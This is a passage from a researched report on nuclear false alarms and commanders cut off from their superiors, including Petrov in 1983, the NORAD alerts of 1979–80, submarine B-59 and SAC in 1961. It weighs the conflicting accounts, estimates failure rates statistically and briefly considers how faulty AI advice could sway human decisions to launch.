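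The main argument for using simulations despite these limits is that only they let researchers vary the conditions deliberately. Only one country has ever used nuclear weapons in war, at a time when no other country had them. Bethany Goldblum, who helped to study an online nuclear wargame called SIGNAL, says in Popular Science's *How a video game could help us better understand nuclear war* that nobody wants real-world experiments on nuclear use. Real false alarms provide evidence about actual officers, but each happened once, to particular people, with several conditions changing together. Researchers cannot rerun one with a single condition changed, such as whether the telephone line worked.

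In a simulation, a researcher could give everyone the same warning and standing orders, then cut half of them off from headquarters. If two-thirds of those still in contact launched, each group would need roughly 130 people to give an 80% chance of detecting a fall to one-half, or a similar change, among those cut off. The Nuclear Biscuit reportedly had 79 participants in total, too few for even one such group. Testing whether a rule against firing worked equally well with and without contact would take more people, and recruiting several hundred missile or air defence officers would require the cooperation of their armed forces.

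## False alarms in nuclear warning centres

Officers in nuclear warning centres have had to judge many false warnings of attack, and as far as outsiders know, none led to a nuclear launch. Unlike participants in a simulation, these officers had reason to think millions of people might die. They also had advantages an isolated crew would lack. In the best-documented cases they could telephone colleagues or superiors, and most could compare the warning with a second set of instruments.

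### Stanislav Petrov's decision

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, a bunker near Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's Oko satellites, which monitored American missile bases for the heat of a launch. Shortly after midnight the computer reported one missile launch, then four more. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had reached a satellite at an unusual angle, and the software had misclassified it as rocket exhaust. Less than four weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard, and Soviet leaders feared an American first strike.

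Petrov did not control any missiles. According to *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), an article from the Russian research institute PIR Center, his orders were to report an alarm to the main missile warning centre, where other officers would compare it with data from other sensors before informing the leadership. The computer also sent its alarm up the chain of command automatically, so Petrov could not keep the warning from his superiors, but he could tell them whether to believe it. He told the news agency TASS that he rang his command after two minutes and said that the alarm was false and the computer had failed.

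He later gave several reasons for this judgement. His training had taught him that an American first strike would be massive, so an attack with five missiles made no sense. He did not fully trust the satellite system, which was new, and he thought the warning had passed through its 30 layers of verification too quickly. His reasoning about the number of missiles worked only because the false alarm was small, and it would have supported a real attack if the computer had reported a thousand.

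In some accounts, Petrov also mentioned that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. But most ground radars cannot detect a missile until it rises above the horizon, which would take many minutes for one launched from the American Midwest. The lack of radar confirmation would be evidence against an attack only once the missiles should have been visible, so it could hardly have reassured Petrov after two minutes.

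His accounts also differ on whether the operators in the bunker, who watched the satellites' pictures on monitors, could help him. According to the PIR Center, Petrov said in some interviews that his rules forbade him to use what they saw, and in others that he relied on their failure to see a launch. He also gave several different reasons for leaving the army. The PIR Center's article accuses him of embellishing the story, but it is openly hostile to his fame in the West and takes many of its facts from letters by one retired general, Vasily Lata. People interviewed decades after a frightening night can contradict themselves without lying, but Petrov's conflicting accounts of the pictures leave it unclear whether he had an independent check, however poor, or only his own reasoning.

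Stanislav Petrov was less certain than the popular story suggests, and said in 2013 that he had never been sure the alarm was false. He credited his civilian training for his decision, and thought that his colleagues, who were all professional soldiers, would have reported an attack in his place. He may have been wrong about them, but he believed that on another night an officer could have endorsed a false alarm and passed it up the chain of command.

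Such an endorsement would probably not have started a war. At least three more command centres, up to the General Staff, would have assessed the alarm. Soviet forces planned mainly to retaliate after nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, so even a warning that everyone believed would probably have led at most to a preliminary command, which prepared missiles for launch without launching them. Lata adds that the satellites were still on trial and not yet part of the system for controlling the missiles, although other accounts have them in service from 1982. Bruce Blair argued instead that Soviet leaders were expecting an attack and would have retaliated if told that one had begun. When Petrov picked up the telephone, he did not know what his superiors would do.

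### A test scenario on live screens

American warning officers had more instruments to compare. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, explained to the Senate Armed Services Committee that satellites detected the heat of a launch and radars then tracked the missile. Four command posts shared the information, including NORAD in Colorado, the Pentagon's command centre, and the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. Duty officers first evaluated an ambiguous warning by telephone in a "missile display conference". If it still looked dangerous, they brought in senior commanders through a "threat assessment conference". A "missile attack conference" would have added the President, but nobody had called one by October 1980.

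On 9 November 1979, test software simulating a mass Soviet attack got into NORAD's live warning displays. Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, forwarded Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, for President Carter. Brown wrote that NORAD's staff could not tell at once that the attack was simulated. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed inconsistencies. The satellites were working normally and had detected no launches. The radars had picked up no submarine-launched missiles, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 on their way. A threat assessment conference judged the attack false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from the appearance of the test data to NORAD's assessment, so the two times may be measured from different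 starting points.

By then NORAD had launched ten fighters. The President's airborne command post had also taken off, without him aboard, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Accounts conflict on whether the nuclear forces went to a higher state of alert. Brown told Carter that none had. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* describes missile crews on heightened alert and bomber crews on their way to their planes, and Kimball (2019) writes that both forces went on full alert. Brown had better access to the facts and was writing in secret, but he also wanted to reassure the President and suggested points to stress if Congress or the press asked questions.

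Petrov's reasoning from the number of missiles would not have helped here, because the simulated attack was as large as officers expected a real one to be. Only the sensor data showed that it was false, so a crew that saw only NORAD's display would have had little reason to doubt it.

### The faulty chip of 1980

A broken component caused the next series of alarms. In the Defense Department's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown told the President about three incidents that occurred within ten days. On 28 May a display at SAC showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, too briefly for anyone to act.

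Early on 3 June the same display showed two missiles launched from submarines, and the number soon jumped to 200. SAC officers telephoned NORAD, whose staff saw no missiles. Less than two minutes after the first warning, SAC still ordered its bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. Twelve minutes into the alarm, the Pentagon's screens also began to show an attack, including 220 intercontinental missiles that had supposedly already landed.

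The fault was in a device that turned NORAD's results into messages for the other command posts. A 46-cent integrated circuit in the device was randomly putting 2s where there should have been 0s. The satellites and radars showed nothing, and the false figures at SAC and the Pentagon did not match. Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, told Carter that officers recognised the error within two to three minutes, though the conference lasted another half an hour. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no threat.

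On 6 June NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, which then caused a second false attack warning. A program that engineers had installed to catch the error failed. The bomber crews started their engines again and stood down 17 minutes after the alarm began.

In both June alarms, officers stopped the escalation only after its first step. SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers on any indication of attack, even an ambiguous one, because aircraft on the ground would have only minutes to escape. Hart and Goldwater defended this as prudent, since starting engines did not launch the aircraft and crews needed many further orders before they could attack. But SAC later changed the rule to require the duty officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's warning with data directly from the sensors before alerting the bombers.

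The Soviet Union might also have noticed these precautions and taken some of its own. After the 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to Carter that such errors were extremely dangerous. The National Security Archive recounts that when journalists asked in 1980 whether the two sides could set off a chain reaction of alerts, a Pentagon official would not rule it out and said he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

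At least one senior official seems to have believed an alarm. Robert Gates, later the Defense Secretary, wrote in a 1996 memoir that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report about 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. A minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. The story is second-hand, since Gates heard it from Brzezinski, and its date is uncertain. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates it to November 1979, whereas Kimball gives 3 June 1980, which fits the time of Odom's first call better because that alarm began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington.

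If Gates's account is right, Brzezinski had decided to recommend retaliation before information from a second source changed his mind. Of these alarms, this one is closest to the case of an operator who believes the warning. But Brzezinski had a working telephone, and without it he might have had no reason to change his mind.

### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995, the Russian warning system detected a real rocket, a Black Brant XII that Norwegian and American scientists had launched from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. On radar, it resembled a Trident missile from an American submarine. Norway had notified Russia of the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crews.

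The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, who announced the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. The briefcase is a communications device that lets Russia's leaders confer and authorise a launch. Officers kept tracking the rocket and, by the usual account, took about eight minutes to establish that it was heading away from Russia. Russia also had satellites that could show whether missiles had been launched from bases in the United States. Some accounts say that Russian submarines went on higher alert, but the evidence for this is weaker.

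Sceptics suspect that Yeltsin exaggerated the danger for political effect. Relations with Washington were fairly good, and nobody had an obvious motive for a surprise attack. But one missile was a more plausible threat in 1995 than five had been in 1983. A single nuclear explosion at high altitude could have blinded Russian radars before a larger strike, so officers could not dismiss the rocket because it was alone. They needed to see where it went, and they had the radar and the time to do so.

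### The Hawaii missile alert

The state emergency management officer who sent Hawaii's false missile alert on 13 January 2018 believed that an attack was under way, although his colleagues could have told him otherwise. He could warn the public but had no control over weapons. The Federal Communications Commission, the US broadcasting regulator, published its final report on the alert that April.

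At about 8:05 a.m. the night supervisor began an unannounced drill during the shift change. He played the day shift a recorded message that imitated a call from US Pacific Command. The recording opened and closed with the words "exercise, exercise, exercise", but it also contained the sentence "this is not a drill", which was not in the agency's exercise script. The officer stated in writing that he heard this sentence but not the word "exercise". Others in the room understood that it was a drill. The day supervisor thought the drill was only for the outgoing shift, and was not in position to oversee the officers who received the call.

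The officer opened the alert software, selected the live alert, and clicked yes when asked to confirm. At 8:07 phones across Hawaii told people to seek immediate shelter from an incoming ballistic missile. The confirmation prompt could prevent an accidental click, but someone who believed the attack was real would still click yes. The agency did not require a second person to approve live alerts until after the incident.

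State officials learned of the mistake almost at once, and by about 8:10 they had confirmed with the military that nobody had launched a missile. The agency cancelled the alert at about 8:12, but this only stopped the system from sending it to more phones and did not notify anyone that it was false. The agency had no plan for correcting a false alert and no message ready to send. Its staff posted on social media at 8:20, consulted the federal emergency agency about what kind of message to use, and then had to write the correction and enter it into the system. The correction did not reach phones until 8:45, 38 minutes after the alert.

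A state investigation reported that the officer had confused drills with real events at least twice before. He later told reporters that he had been certain the attack was real and had done what his training required. Given that belief, sending the alert was sensible, because it would have saved lives in a real attack, while a false alert would cause fear and disruption. His mistake is therefore a poor guide to whether he would have fired a weapon, which would need much stronger evidence to justify. It does show how quickly an officer can come to believe in an attack, even when colleagues in the same room know there isn't one. The delay afterwards also shows that recognising a false alarm does not help the people who have received it until someone has a way to tell them.

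### Scott Sagan and his critics

Officials found the American alarms reassuring. Hart and Goldwater concluded that "the total system worked properly", because people had correctly judged the data to be false and prevented any irrevocable reaction. Brown told Carter after the 1979 alarm that the system corrected errors before they spread dangerously. In his June 1980 reports, he was more worried about the computers but remained confident that "human safeguards" would catch every false alert.

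The political scientist Scott Sagan took the opposite view in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of accidents and near-accidents with American nuclear weapons. He drew on Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems that have complicated interactions between their parts and leave little time to intervene. A single cause can disable several safeguards at once, and adding safeguards can make the system so complicated that it fails in ways nobody foresaw.

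The 1980 alarms fit this argument. NORAD constantly sent filler messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles, so when the faulty chip changed the zeros, the messages became false warnings. NORAD's staff had no screen showing what they were sending, so they could not see the false warnings when SAC telephoned. Engineers later changed the format of the filler messages and added the missing screen.

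Tests caused false alarms more than once. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, by Sagan's account, operators at a radar in New Jersey reported a missile from Cuba heading for Florida because a test tape was running just as a satellite came over the horizon. Test software also caused the alarm of November 1979. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests but had not received the money. After the alarm, Brown assured Carter that new rules on connecting the test computer had made a repeat impossible.

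Four months later, test data nevertheless entered the system as real data twice, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). On 5 March a computer at a new radar site treated a simulated missile as real. On 6 March an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position.

The March errors also support the officials' view. A general supervised each test, and for the second, staff gave every user 72 hours' notice and kept a voice line open between the command posts. Staff recognised both errors immediately, and no forces reacted. NORAD had failed to stop test data from escaping, but these precautions made the errors much easier to handle.

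Sagan also asked what might have happened in worse circumstances. The Soviet Union might have been testing missiles during a false alarm, or a political crisis might have made commanders more nervous. On an ordinary day, a missile test is unlikely to coincide with a false alarm. NORAD's officers held 78 conferences in 1979 on detections that might have threatened North America. Suppose each detection stayed ambiguous for ten minutes (an invented figure) and a false alarm lasts six. If the two are unrelated, a given alarm has about a 1 in 400 chance of overlapping with such a detection (78 × 16 minutes, divided by the 525,600 minutes in a year). The chance would be higher in a crisis, because both sides move forces, hold exercises and run their equipment harder at the same time.

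Todd La Porte, a political scientist who studied organisations with unusually good safety records, objected in 1994 that Sagan had made a straw man of this research. La Porte and his colleagues had tried to explain how a few organisations avoided serious accidents for long periods, and had not claimed that good management could rule accidents out. Both sides can accept that duty officers caught every known false alarm and might fail to catch a future one. They disagree more about what an organisation learns from a near miss. Sagan argued that officials preferred to blame a chip or a wrong tape rather than their own system design. After June 1980, officials replaced equipment but also changed the design of the message format and SAC's alert rule.

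### What a record without launches can prove

Suppose each false alarm carries the same unknown chance, p, of ending in a mistaken launch, and that one alarm has no effect on the next. The chance of getting through n alarms with no launch is then (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians often look for the p at which such a record would have only a 5% chance of occurring. This gives the 95% upper limit:

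p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Even if people had handled every comparable alarm correctly, the record could not rule out a launch rate of about 45% per alarm after 5 alarms, 26% after 10 or 10% after 30. These figures are upper limits, and the true rate could be far lower, but a handful of successes cannot prove that it is low.

The result depends heavily on what counts as an alarm. The table shows the formula's results using Hart and Goldwater's figures for January 1979 to June 1980, when there were no launches.

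| What counts as one alarm | Number | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Conference on a routine detection or sensor change | 3,703 | 0.08% |
| Conference on a possible threat to North America | 147 | 2% |
| Threat assessment conference | 4 | 53% |
| Missile attack conference | 0 | 100% |

The first row is not reassuring, because a routine detection does not test officers as severely as a convincing attack. The third row is more relevant, but one of its four conferences concerned real missiles. On 15 March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four missiles from the Kuril Islands, and the possible impact area of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980) reported to Brzezinski in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that commanders ended the conference after five minutes, once they had established that the missiles would land in Soviet territory.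 No test in this period involved an isolated operator who believed the attack was real, so the formula cannot set any limit below 100% for that case.

The alarms were not independent of one another either. One chip caused all three incidents of May and June 1980, and officers who had seen it fail on 3 June had good reason to doubt it on 6 June. Officers also relied on the same sensors each time, so seven false alarms caught using satellite data would be little evidence that they could catch one caused by the satellites.

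A low failure rate can still add up to a high risk if alarms are common. At the 2% limit in the table's second row, the chance of at least one mistaken launch in the next 50 comparable alarms would be 64%. The real failure rate must be well below 2%, because the United States alone handled 147 such detections in 18 months and went decades more without a mistaken launch. But this evidence, too, comes mostly from alarms that were easy to identify as false.

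### Secret alarms and missing witnesses

Nobody outside the armed forces knows how many serious false alarms have occurred. NORAD kept no records of false data from its own computers and communications before June 1980, and its spokesmen could only estimate that such data appeared two or three times a year. The incident of 28 May 1980 stayed secret for decades. Blair wrote in the early 1990s that American warning systems had continued to fail after 1980 without triggering alerts. Much less is public about Soviet false alarms, and almost nothing about those of newer nuclear states.

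At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, Odom joined a conference about a missile apparently fired from a submarine off Oregon. One of three West Coast radars had reported the launch with high confidence. Odom wondered how to use the four or five minutes that remained, and later called the experience "chilling", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) wrote that the Pentagon duty officer should technically have called another conference that included Brzezinski, Brown and the military's most senior general, but had not done so at once.

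The Senate report attributed this alarm to a rocket body falling out of orbit. But two days after the alarm, Odom (1979) wrote in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* that the cause was undetermined and that a falling Soviet object looked less probable after further investigation. Investigators may have changed their minds again before the Senate report appeared a year later, but if they did not, the report overstated the certainty of its explanation.

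A government could keep secret that an officer had confirmed a false attack and been overruled by someone more senior, but it could not hide a nuclear strike. The absence of launches is therefore much better evidence about whole chains of command than about any one person in them. Officers who judged an alarm correctly also have more to gain from talking about it than officers who insisted that the missiles were real. Petrov, for example, became famous after his former commander described the incident in the 1990s.

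The lack of mistaken nuclear launches in the historical record may be only weak evidence that the risk was low, because a nuclear war might have left no one able to write that history. People can look back only on a past that allowed them to exist, and in 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called the resulting gap in the evidence the "anthropic shadow". If every mistaken launch would have killed all possible observers, anyone who looked at the record would find no launches, whether the risk had been high or low. The effect is probably weaker for nuclear alarms than for an event that kills everyone. Many people would have survived a mistaken launch of one missile, or even a fairly large exchange, and could have reported it, so the lack of such reports is some evidence that the risk was not very high.

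## Nuclear commanders cut off from their superiors

Petrov and the American duty officers could all telephone someone else. Nuclear forces have rarely lost contact while an attack seemed possible. In the first of the two best-known cases, in November 1961, the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC) lost touch with its warning radars. In the second, in October 1962, the captain of the Soviet submarine B-59 could not reach Moscow while American ships dropped explosives around him. One veteran has described a third case, on Okinawa, but his former colleagues dispute it. No machine recommended firing in any of these cases, so they are evidence about isolation and belief rather than automation.

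### The explosions around B-59

B-59 was one of four diesel submarines that left the Soviet Arctic on 1 October 1962 for the Cuban port of Mariel. Each carried one nuclear torpedo about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The US Navy was hunting the submarines but did not know about these weapons, according to *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002). Its ships had orders to use practice depth charges the size of hand grenades to make the submarines surface and identify themselves, but not to attack them.

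On 24 October Washington sent other governments, including the Soviet government, a notice explaining the signal. American ships would drop four or five "harmless" charges, and a submarine that heard them should surface on an easterly course. The National Security Archive (2012) reports that the Soviet commanders later said they had never received this notice. If so, the crew of B-59 did not have its explanation of the signal when the explosions began days later.

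Vadim Orlov, who led a radio intelligence team aboard, gave the best-known account of what followed on 27 October. In the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, translated from a 2002 book by the Russian journalist Alexander Mozgovoi, he compared the explosions to sitting in a metal barrel while someone hit it with a sledgehammer. The batteries were almost flat and only the emergency lights worked. The temperature was 45 to 50°C in the compartments and up to 60°C in the engine room, and men were fainting from the heat and carbon dioxide. After about four hours, a stronger explosion made the crew think they were about to die.

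The captain, Valentin Savitsky, had been unable to reach the General Staff. By Orlov's account, he ordered the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo to prepare it. "Maybe the war has already started up there," he shouted, adding that they would sink the American ships even if they died themselves. He then calmed down and consulted the submarine brigade's chief of staff, Vasili Arkhipov, and the deputy political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, before bringing the submarine to the surface.

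Even in this account, Savitsky said only that war might have begun, though he clearly thought the Americans were attacking his submarine. He had little information because the submarines had followed the crisis mainly through snatches of American public radio.

### Conflicting accounts of Savitsky's order

In his only known public account, the 1997 talk *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, Arkhipov said the most dangerous moment came after B-59 had surfaced. He said an American aircraft flew just above the conning tower, blinded everyone there with searchlights and fired its cannon. For a few moments the captain could not see or give orders. When his sight returned, he realised the aircraft was firing past the submarine. Arkhipov said a captain in that position could have dived by instinct at the first burst. Once underwater, the crew would have considered themselves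 at war without asking whether the aircraft had been aiming at them.

Arkhipov did not discuss the nuclear torpedo or mention any part he had played. He was furious about a 1995 newspaper article that revealed the incident, and saw the article as an attack on the Soviet armed forces. His silence is therefore weak evidence that nothing happened.

Ryurik Ketov, who commanded one of the other submarines, gave a third version in 2012 to Svetlana Savranskaya, a historian at the National Security Archive. He said Savitsky had panicked on the conning tower, believing war had begun, and had called for an urgent dive and the nuclear torpedo. A signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, so Savitsky could not get below quickly. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling, called Savitsky back and calmed him down, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

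Ketov was not aboard B-59, so he must have heard this from somebody else, but the National Security Archive (2022) largely adopts his version. It says that Orlov and two other B-59 officers, Anatoly Leonenko and Viktor Mikhailov, confirm that Savitsky called for the torpedo, although none of the three saw what happened on the conning tower. But Peace News points out that all three placed the order while the submarine was submerged. George Mason University puts the order at 5 p.m. Eastern time, which would also be before B-59 surfaced that night, but such an exact time calls for caution because no known document records the order.

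The difference matters for human override. If Savitsky gave the order underwater, he changed his mind without any news from outside, after talking to two officers who were as isolated as he was. If he gave it on the conning tower, Arkhipov had new evidence because he could see the American signals.

Burr and Blanton wrote in 2002 that the commanders of the other submarines did not believe Savitsky gave the order. Ketov was one of those commanders, so either he later changed his mind or they had never all agreed. Orlov himself thought an accident, with exhausted men handling failing equipment, was a greater danger than a deliberate launch.

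Ordering a crew to prepare a torpedo is also different from ordering them to fire it. Burr and Blanton retell a story from a book by Peter Huchthausen, who served on an American destroyer in the hunt. In the story, Nikolai Shumkov, the captain of B-130, another of the four submarines, ordered his crew to prepare torpedoes, including the nuclear one, to impress the political officer. He then told his subordinates that he did not intend to use it, because the explosion would destroy their own submarine. Savitsky may have meant what he shouted, or he may have been venting his anger.

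Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, concluded from eyewitness interviews and new Russian sources that unreliable communications and broken equipment might more than once have led the commanders to consider using nuclear weapons. The written record does not establish what happened on B-59. In December 1962 the commanders drafted a report for their superiors, probably written by Arkhipov, that described the American pursuit but no incident aboard B-59. The National Security Archive takes this as a sign that they meant to keep the incident secret, but the report would also have mentioned no incident if none had happened. The Russian government has not declassified its records of the operation.

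### Who could fire the torpedo

In the popular version, three officers had to agree before B-59 could fire, and Arkhipov alone refused. National Geographic's *You and Almost Everyone You Know Owe Your Life to This Man* (2016) gives this version but notes that the details are controversial. Arms Control Wonk's *Vasili Alexandrovich Arkipov* (2010) describes, without citing a source, a private agreement among the three officers and a two-to-one vote. Orlov says only that Savitsky consulted Arkhipov and Maslennikov. He mentions no vote and does not say what either man advised.

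The evidence about the captains' formal authority is also inconsistent. The National Security Archive reports that they had spoken instructions to use the nuclear torpedo if an American attack made a hole in the hull. Arkhipov quoted a written instruction that allowed the use of conventional weapons on an order from the navy's commander-in-chief or in case of an armed attack. On B-130, the officer responsible for the nuclear torpedo told Shumkov that they could not arm it without permission from headquarters. The Maritime Executive's *Cuban Missile Crisis* reports that one designated officer on each submarine held the torpedo's keys, and that Ketov remembered the captains' instructions as vague.

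Soviet officers disagreed in the same way about the short-range nuclear weapons on land in Cuba. General Anatoly Gribkov said the defence minister had orally authorised commanders to use them against an American landing, but the minister never signed the written order, according to the National Security Archive. On 27 October Moscow sent a cable restricting their use. A similar cable might not have reached the submarine B-59.

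Savitsky therefore probably needed the cooperation of at least the torpedo officer, but he did not need a code from Moscow. If the spoken instructions were as the Archive describes, he had no authority to fire, because nobody reports that the Americans had holed B-59. A crew without radio contact can check for a hole, but it is much harder for them to judge whether they are under "armed attack", and Arkhipov said that using the weapons depended on how the captain interpreted the situation.

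Arkhipov's position probably helped him restrain Savitsky. He held the same rank as Savitsky and was the brigade's chief of staff. Peace News calls Arkhipov the commander of the whole flotilla, but a memoir by the captain of B-36, posted by George Washington University, names Rear Admiral Evseev as the brigade's commander. Savitsky had lost contact with Moscow, but he still had an officer from his own headquarters with him. A captain who was the most senior person aboard would have been more isolated.

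### Strategic Air Command loses its radars

At about 5 a.m. on 24 November 1961, lights on a board at SAC's underground headquarters in Omaha showed that something had gone wrong with the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System. The system consisted of two giant radar stations, in Greenland and Alaska, that watched for missiles coming over the Arctic. The Air Force built it to give SAC at least 15 minutes' warning before missiles hit, according to Air Defense Command's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*. An enemy would have good reason to destroy the stations first.

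*4-Minute Nightmare* (Fryklund, 1962), a report in the Washington Star, made the incident public the following April. SAC officers tried to check with the air defence headquarters in Colorado Springs and found those lines dead too. Either an attack had begun or the equipment had failed, and both seemed unlikely. Intelligence had reported no Soviet preparations, despite the severe crisis over Berlin, and duplicate and triplicate circuits were supposed to make it impossible to lose every line at once.

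General Thomas Power, SAC's commander, ordered all the bombers on alert to the runways without waiting to find out whether Colorado Springs or the radars had been attacked. He gave the order over a telephone that connected him to every SAC base, and the bombers already had hydrogen bombs aboard. Contact with both sites returned after slightly more than four minutes, and it quickly became clear that nobody had attacked them. SAC let the bombers keep moving as a precaution. Twelve and a half minutes after Power's order, half of SAC's bomber force was waiting to take off, and he then returned the crews to routine alert.

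The backup lines had all run through one point, where the fault occurred. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Threatening Coincidence* traces the fault to a telephone company's switch in Colorado. Like the battery crew in the Bayes example, SAC's officers had mistakenly treated failures with one cause as independent.

Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, also says that only direct contact between an American bomber and one of the radar stations averted a response. This is plausible because SAC had started continuous flights by nuclear-armed bombers that month, and two aircraft a day watched the station at Thule in Greenland. If Thule stopped transmitting, a bomber crew overhead could check whether it was still there.

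Fryklund does not mention the bomber and says the alarm ended because the lines came back. Both accounts could be right if the crew reported during those four minutes, and officials may have preferred not to tell a reporter about the flights. But the foundation's brief summary also refers to three radar stations, although the third, in Britain, did not open until 1963. The word "only" also seems too strong because, according to Fryklund, even bombers that had taken off would have turned back unless they received a further order, which left at least two hours for checking. His information came largely from officials who wanted to show that the safeguards worked, though they described how the bombers were meant to operate.

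Power was isolated in a different way from Savitsky. Power had lost his sources of information but could still reach his bombers, so for four minutes he could escalate more easily than he could check what was happening. He also never had to decide whether to attack, and he could take back his order sending the bombers to the runways.

### The disputed order on Okinawa

In March 2015 the Japanese news agency Kyodo reported that an American missile crew had refused a mistaken order to launch during the Cuban missile crisis. The source was John Bordne, who had been a missile mechanic on Okinawa, a Japanese island then under American control. His crew controlled four Mace B nuclear cruise missiles, which had a range of about 2,200 kilometres. According to *U.S. Veterans Reveal 1962 Nuclear Close Call Dodged in Okinawa* (Ota, 2015), the order came by radio before dawn on 28 October 1962, and its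 codes matched the crew's own.

Bordne said the crew became suspicious because only one of their four missiles was aimed at the Soviet Union and American forces were still at DEFCON 2, one step below the alert level for war. The launch officer stopped the procedure and eventually established that the order was a mistake. In a later version, a lieutenant in charge of another crew went ahead with his launch, so the launch officer sent two airmen to hold that crew at gunpoint. He then asked the major who had sent the order to confirm or cancel it, and the major cancelled it.

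Kyodo said that a second, anonymous veteran had confirmed the story. Stars and Stripes' *Cold War missileers refute Okinawa near launch* reports that the newspaper found this man, who had served on Bordne's crew. He said he had been in the power room and hadn't heard of a launch order until Bordne told him about it decades later. That leaves Bordne as the only witness, and William Bassett, the launch officer he named, is dead.

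Six other airmen who had served at the Okinawa sites disputed the account. One of them, Gene Stirewalt, was on a team that checked the launch crews' work, and said such an incident would have led to an investigation involving his team. Another, Bill Horn, said he had told Kyodo's reporter not to publish the story. Air Force historians found no record of the incident.

Mindling, a veteran of the same type of missile, adds technical objections in *Near Nuclear Launch* (2025), a rebuttal he first wrote in 2016. He found no evidence that American forces in the Pacific ever went to DEFCON 2. A former launch officer told him that crews on Okinawa had no launch keys and did not know their targets, which would remove one of the crew's two reasons for suspicion. But that officer served there from 1965, and procedures might have changed by then. When Mindling first heard Bordne's story, several years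 before Kyodo published it, it did not include the armed airmen. He thinks something unusual may have happened that night and that Bordne's memory has exaggerated it.

Scott Sagan told Stars and Stripes that a mention in the squadron's official history would strongly confirm the story, but that its absence would not disprove it, because organisations sometimes cover up embarrassing events. That possibility justifies looking for more records, but the story still rests on one contested memory, so this report does not count it as an example of human override. Even if it happened as Bordne described, the crew was in contact with its superiors and could ask them about the order.

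### What stopped the escalation

Talking with another officer may have been enough to stop Savitsky, but only if Orlov's version is right. In the other versions, outside evidence and luck mattered more. The captain was too dazzled to give an order in Arkhipov's version, and was stuck behind a man on a stairway in Ketov's. Both times, the short delay allowed someone to see what the Americans were really doing. B-59's flat batteries also helped by forcing it to the surface, where the crew could see what was happening.

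In 1961, outside evidence from either the bomber or the repaired lines settled the matter. SAC had also built delay into its procedures, so its commander could respond to a possible attack without starting a war. Savitsky could prepare the torpedo without firing it, but this was not an equivalent step, because nothing in the accounts suggests that he then needed a second order from Moscow to fire it.

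Three of the four submarines surfaced under American pursuit, and none used its nuclear torpedo. By the same formula as for false alarms, three encounters without a launch are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63% per encounter. Two of the three submarines surfaced after Moscow had agreed on 28 October to withdraw its missiles from Cuba, so the three encounters were not equally severe tests.

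If B-59 had carried trusted software for classifying underwater sounds, and it had labelled the explosions as an attack, the outcome might have been different. The software would have analysed the same noise the crew heard, without the American notice that explained it. Savitsky could still have treated the label as independent confirmation, and Arkhipov would have had to convince him that the captain's judgement and the software's label were both wrong.

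In the student thesis on false nuclear warnings, wrong advice from an AI with a good record raised the share of participants choosing to strike from 8.8% to 31.4%. As a rough estimate, if two such people had to agree and decided independently, the chance that both would strike would rise from 0.8% to about 10%. Requiring a second person's consent would still help, but the wrong advice would make a joint decision to strike about 13 times as likely. Officers sharing one screen would not decide independently, so the real figure could be higher, though a survey cannot predict what naval officers would do.

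Arkhipov would have been in a stronger position on the conning tower, where he could see the signals himself. But people do not always act on direct evidence. In cockpit simulations, pilots have followed false alerts that contradicted their own assessments.

The bomber over Greenland would have been less useful against a false report of missiles than against a communications failure. More than a year before the 1961 alarm, the warning radar had detected the moon and reported an incoming missile. If it had made that mistake again while the lines were down, the station's staff could have told the bomber crew in good faith that missiles were coming, and the crew would have relayed the error to Omaha. The crew could have confirmed independently that the station was still standing, but not whether missiles were coming. The requirement for a further order would then have been a better safeguard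 than the bomber's report, because it would have held the aircraft back even if Power had believed the radar.

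## The isolated crew that shot down Flight PS752

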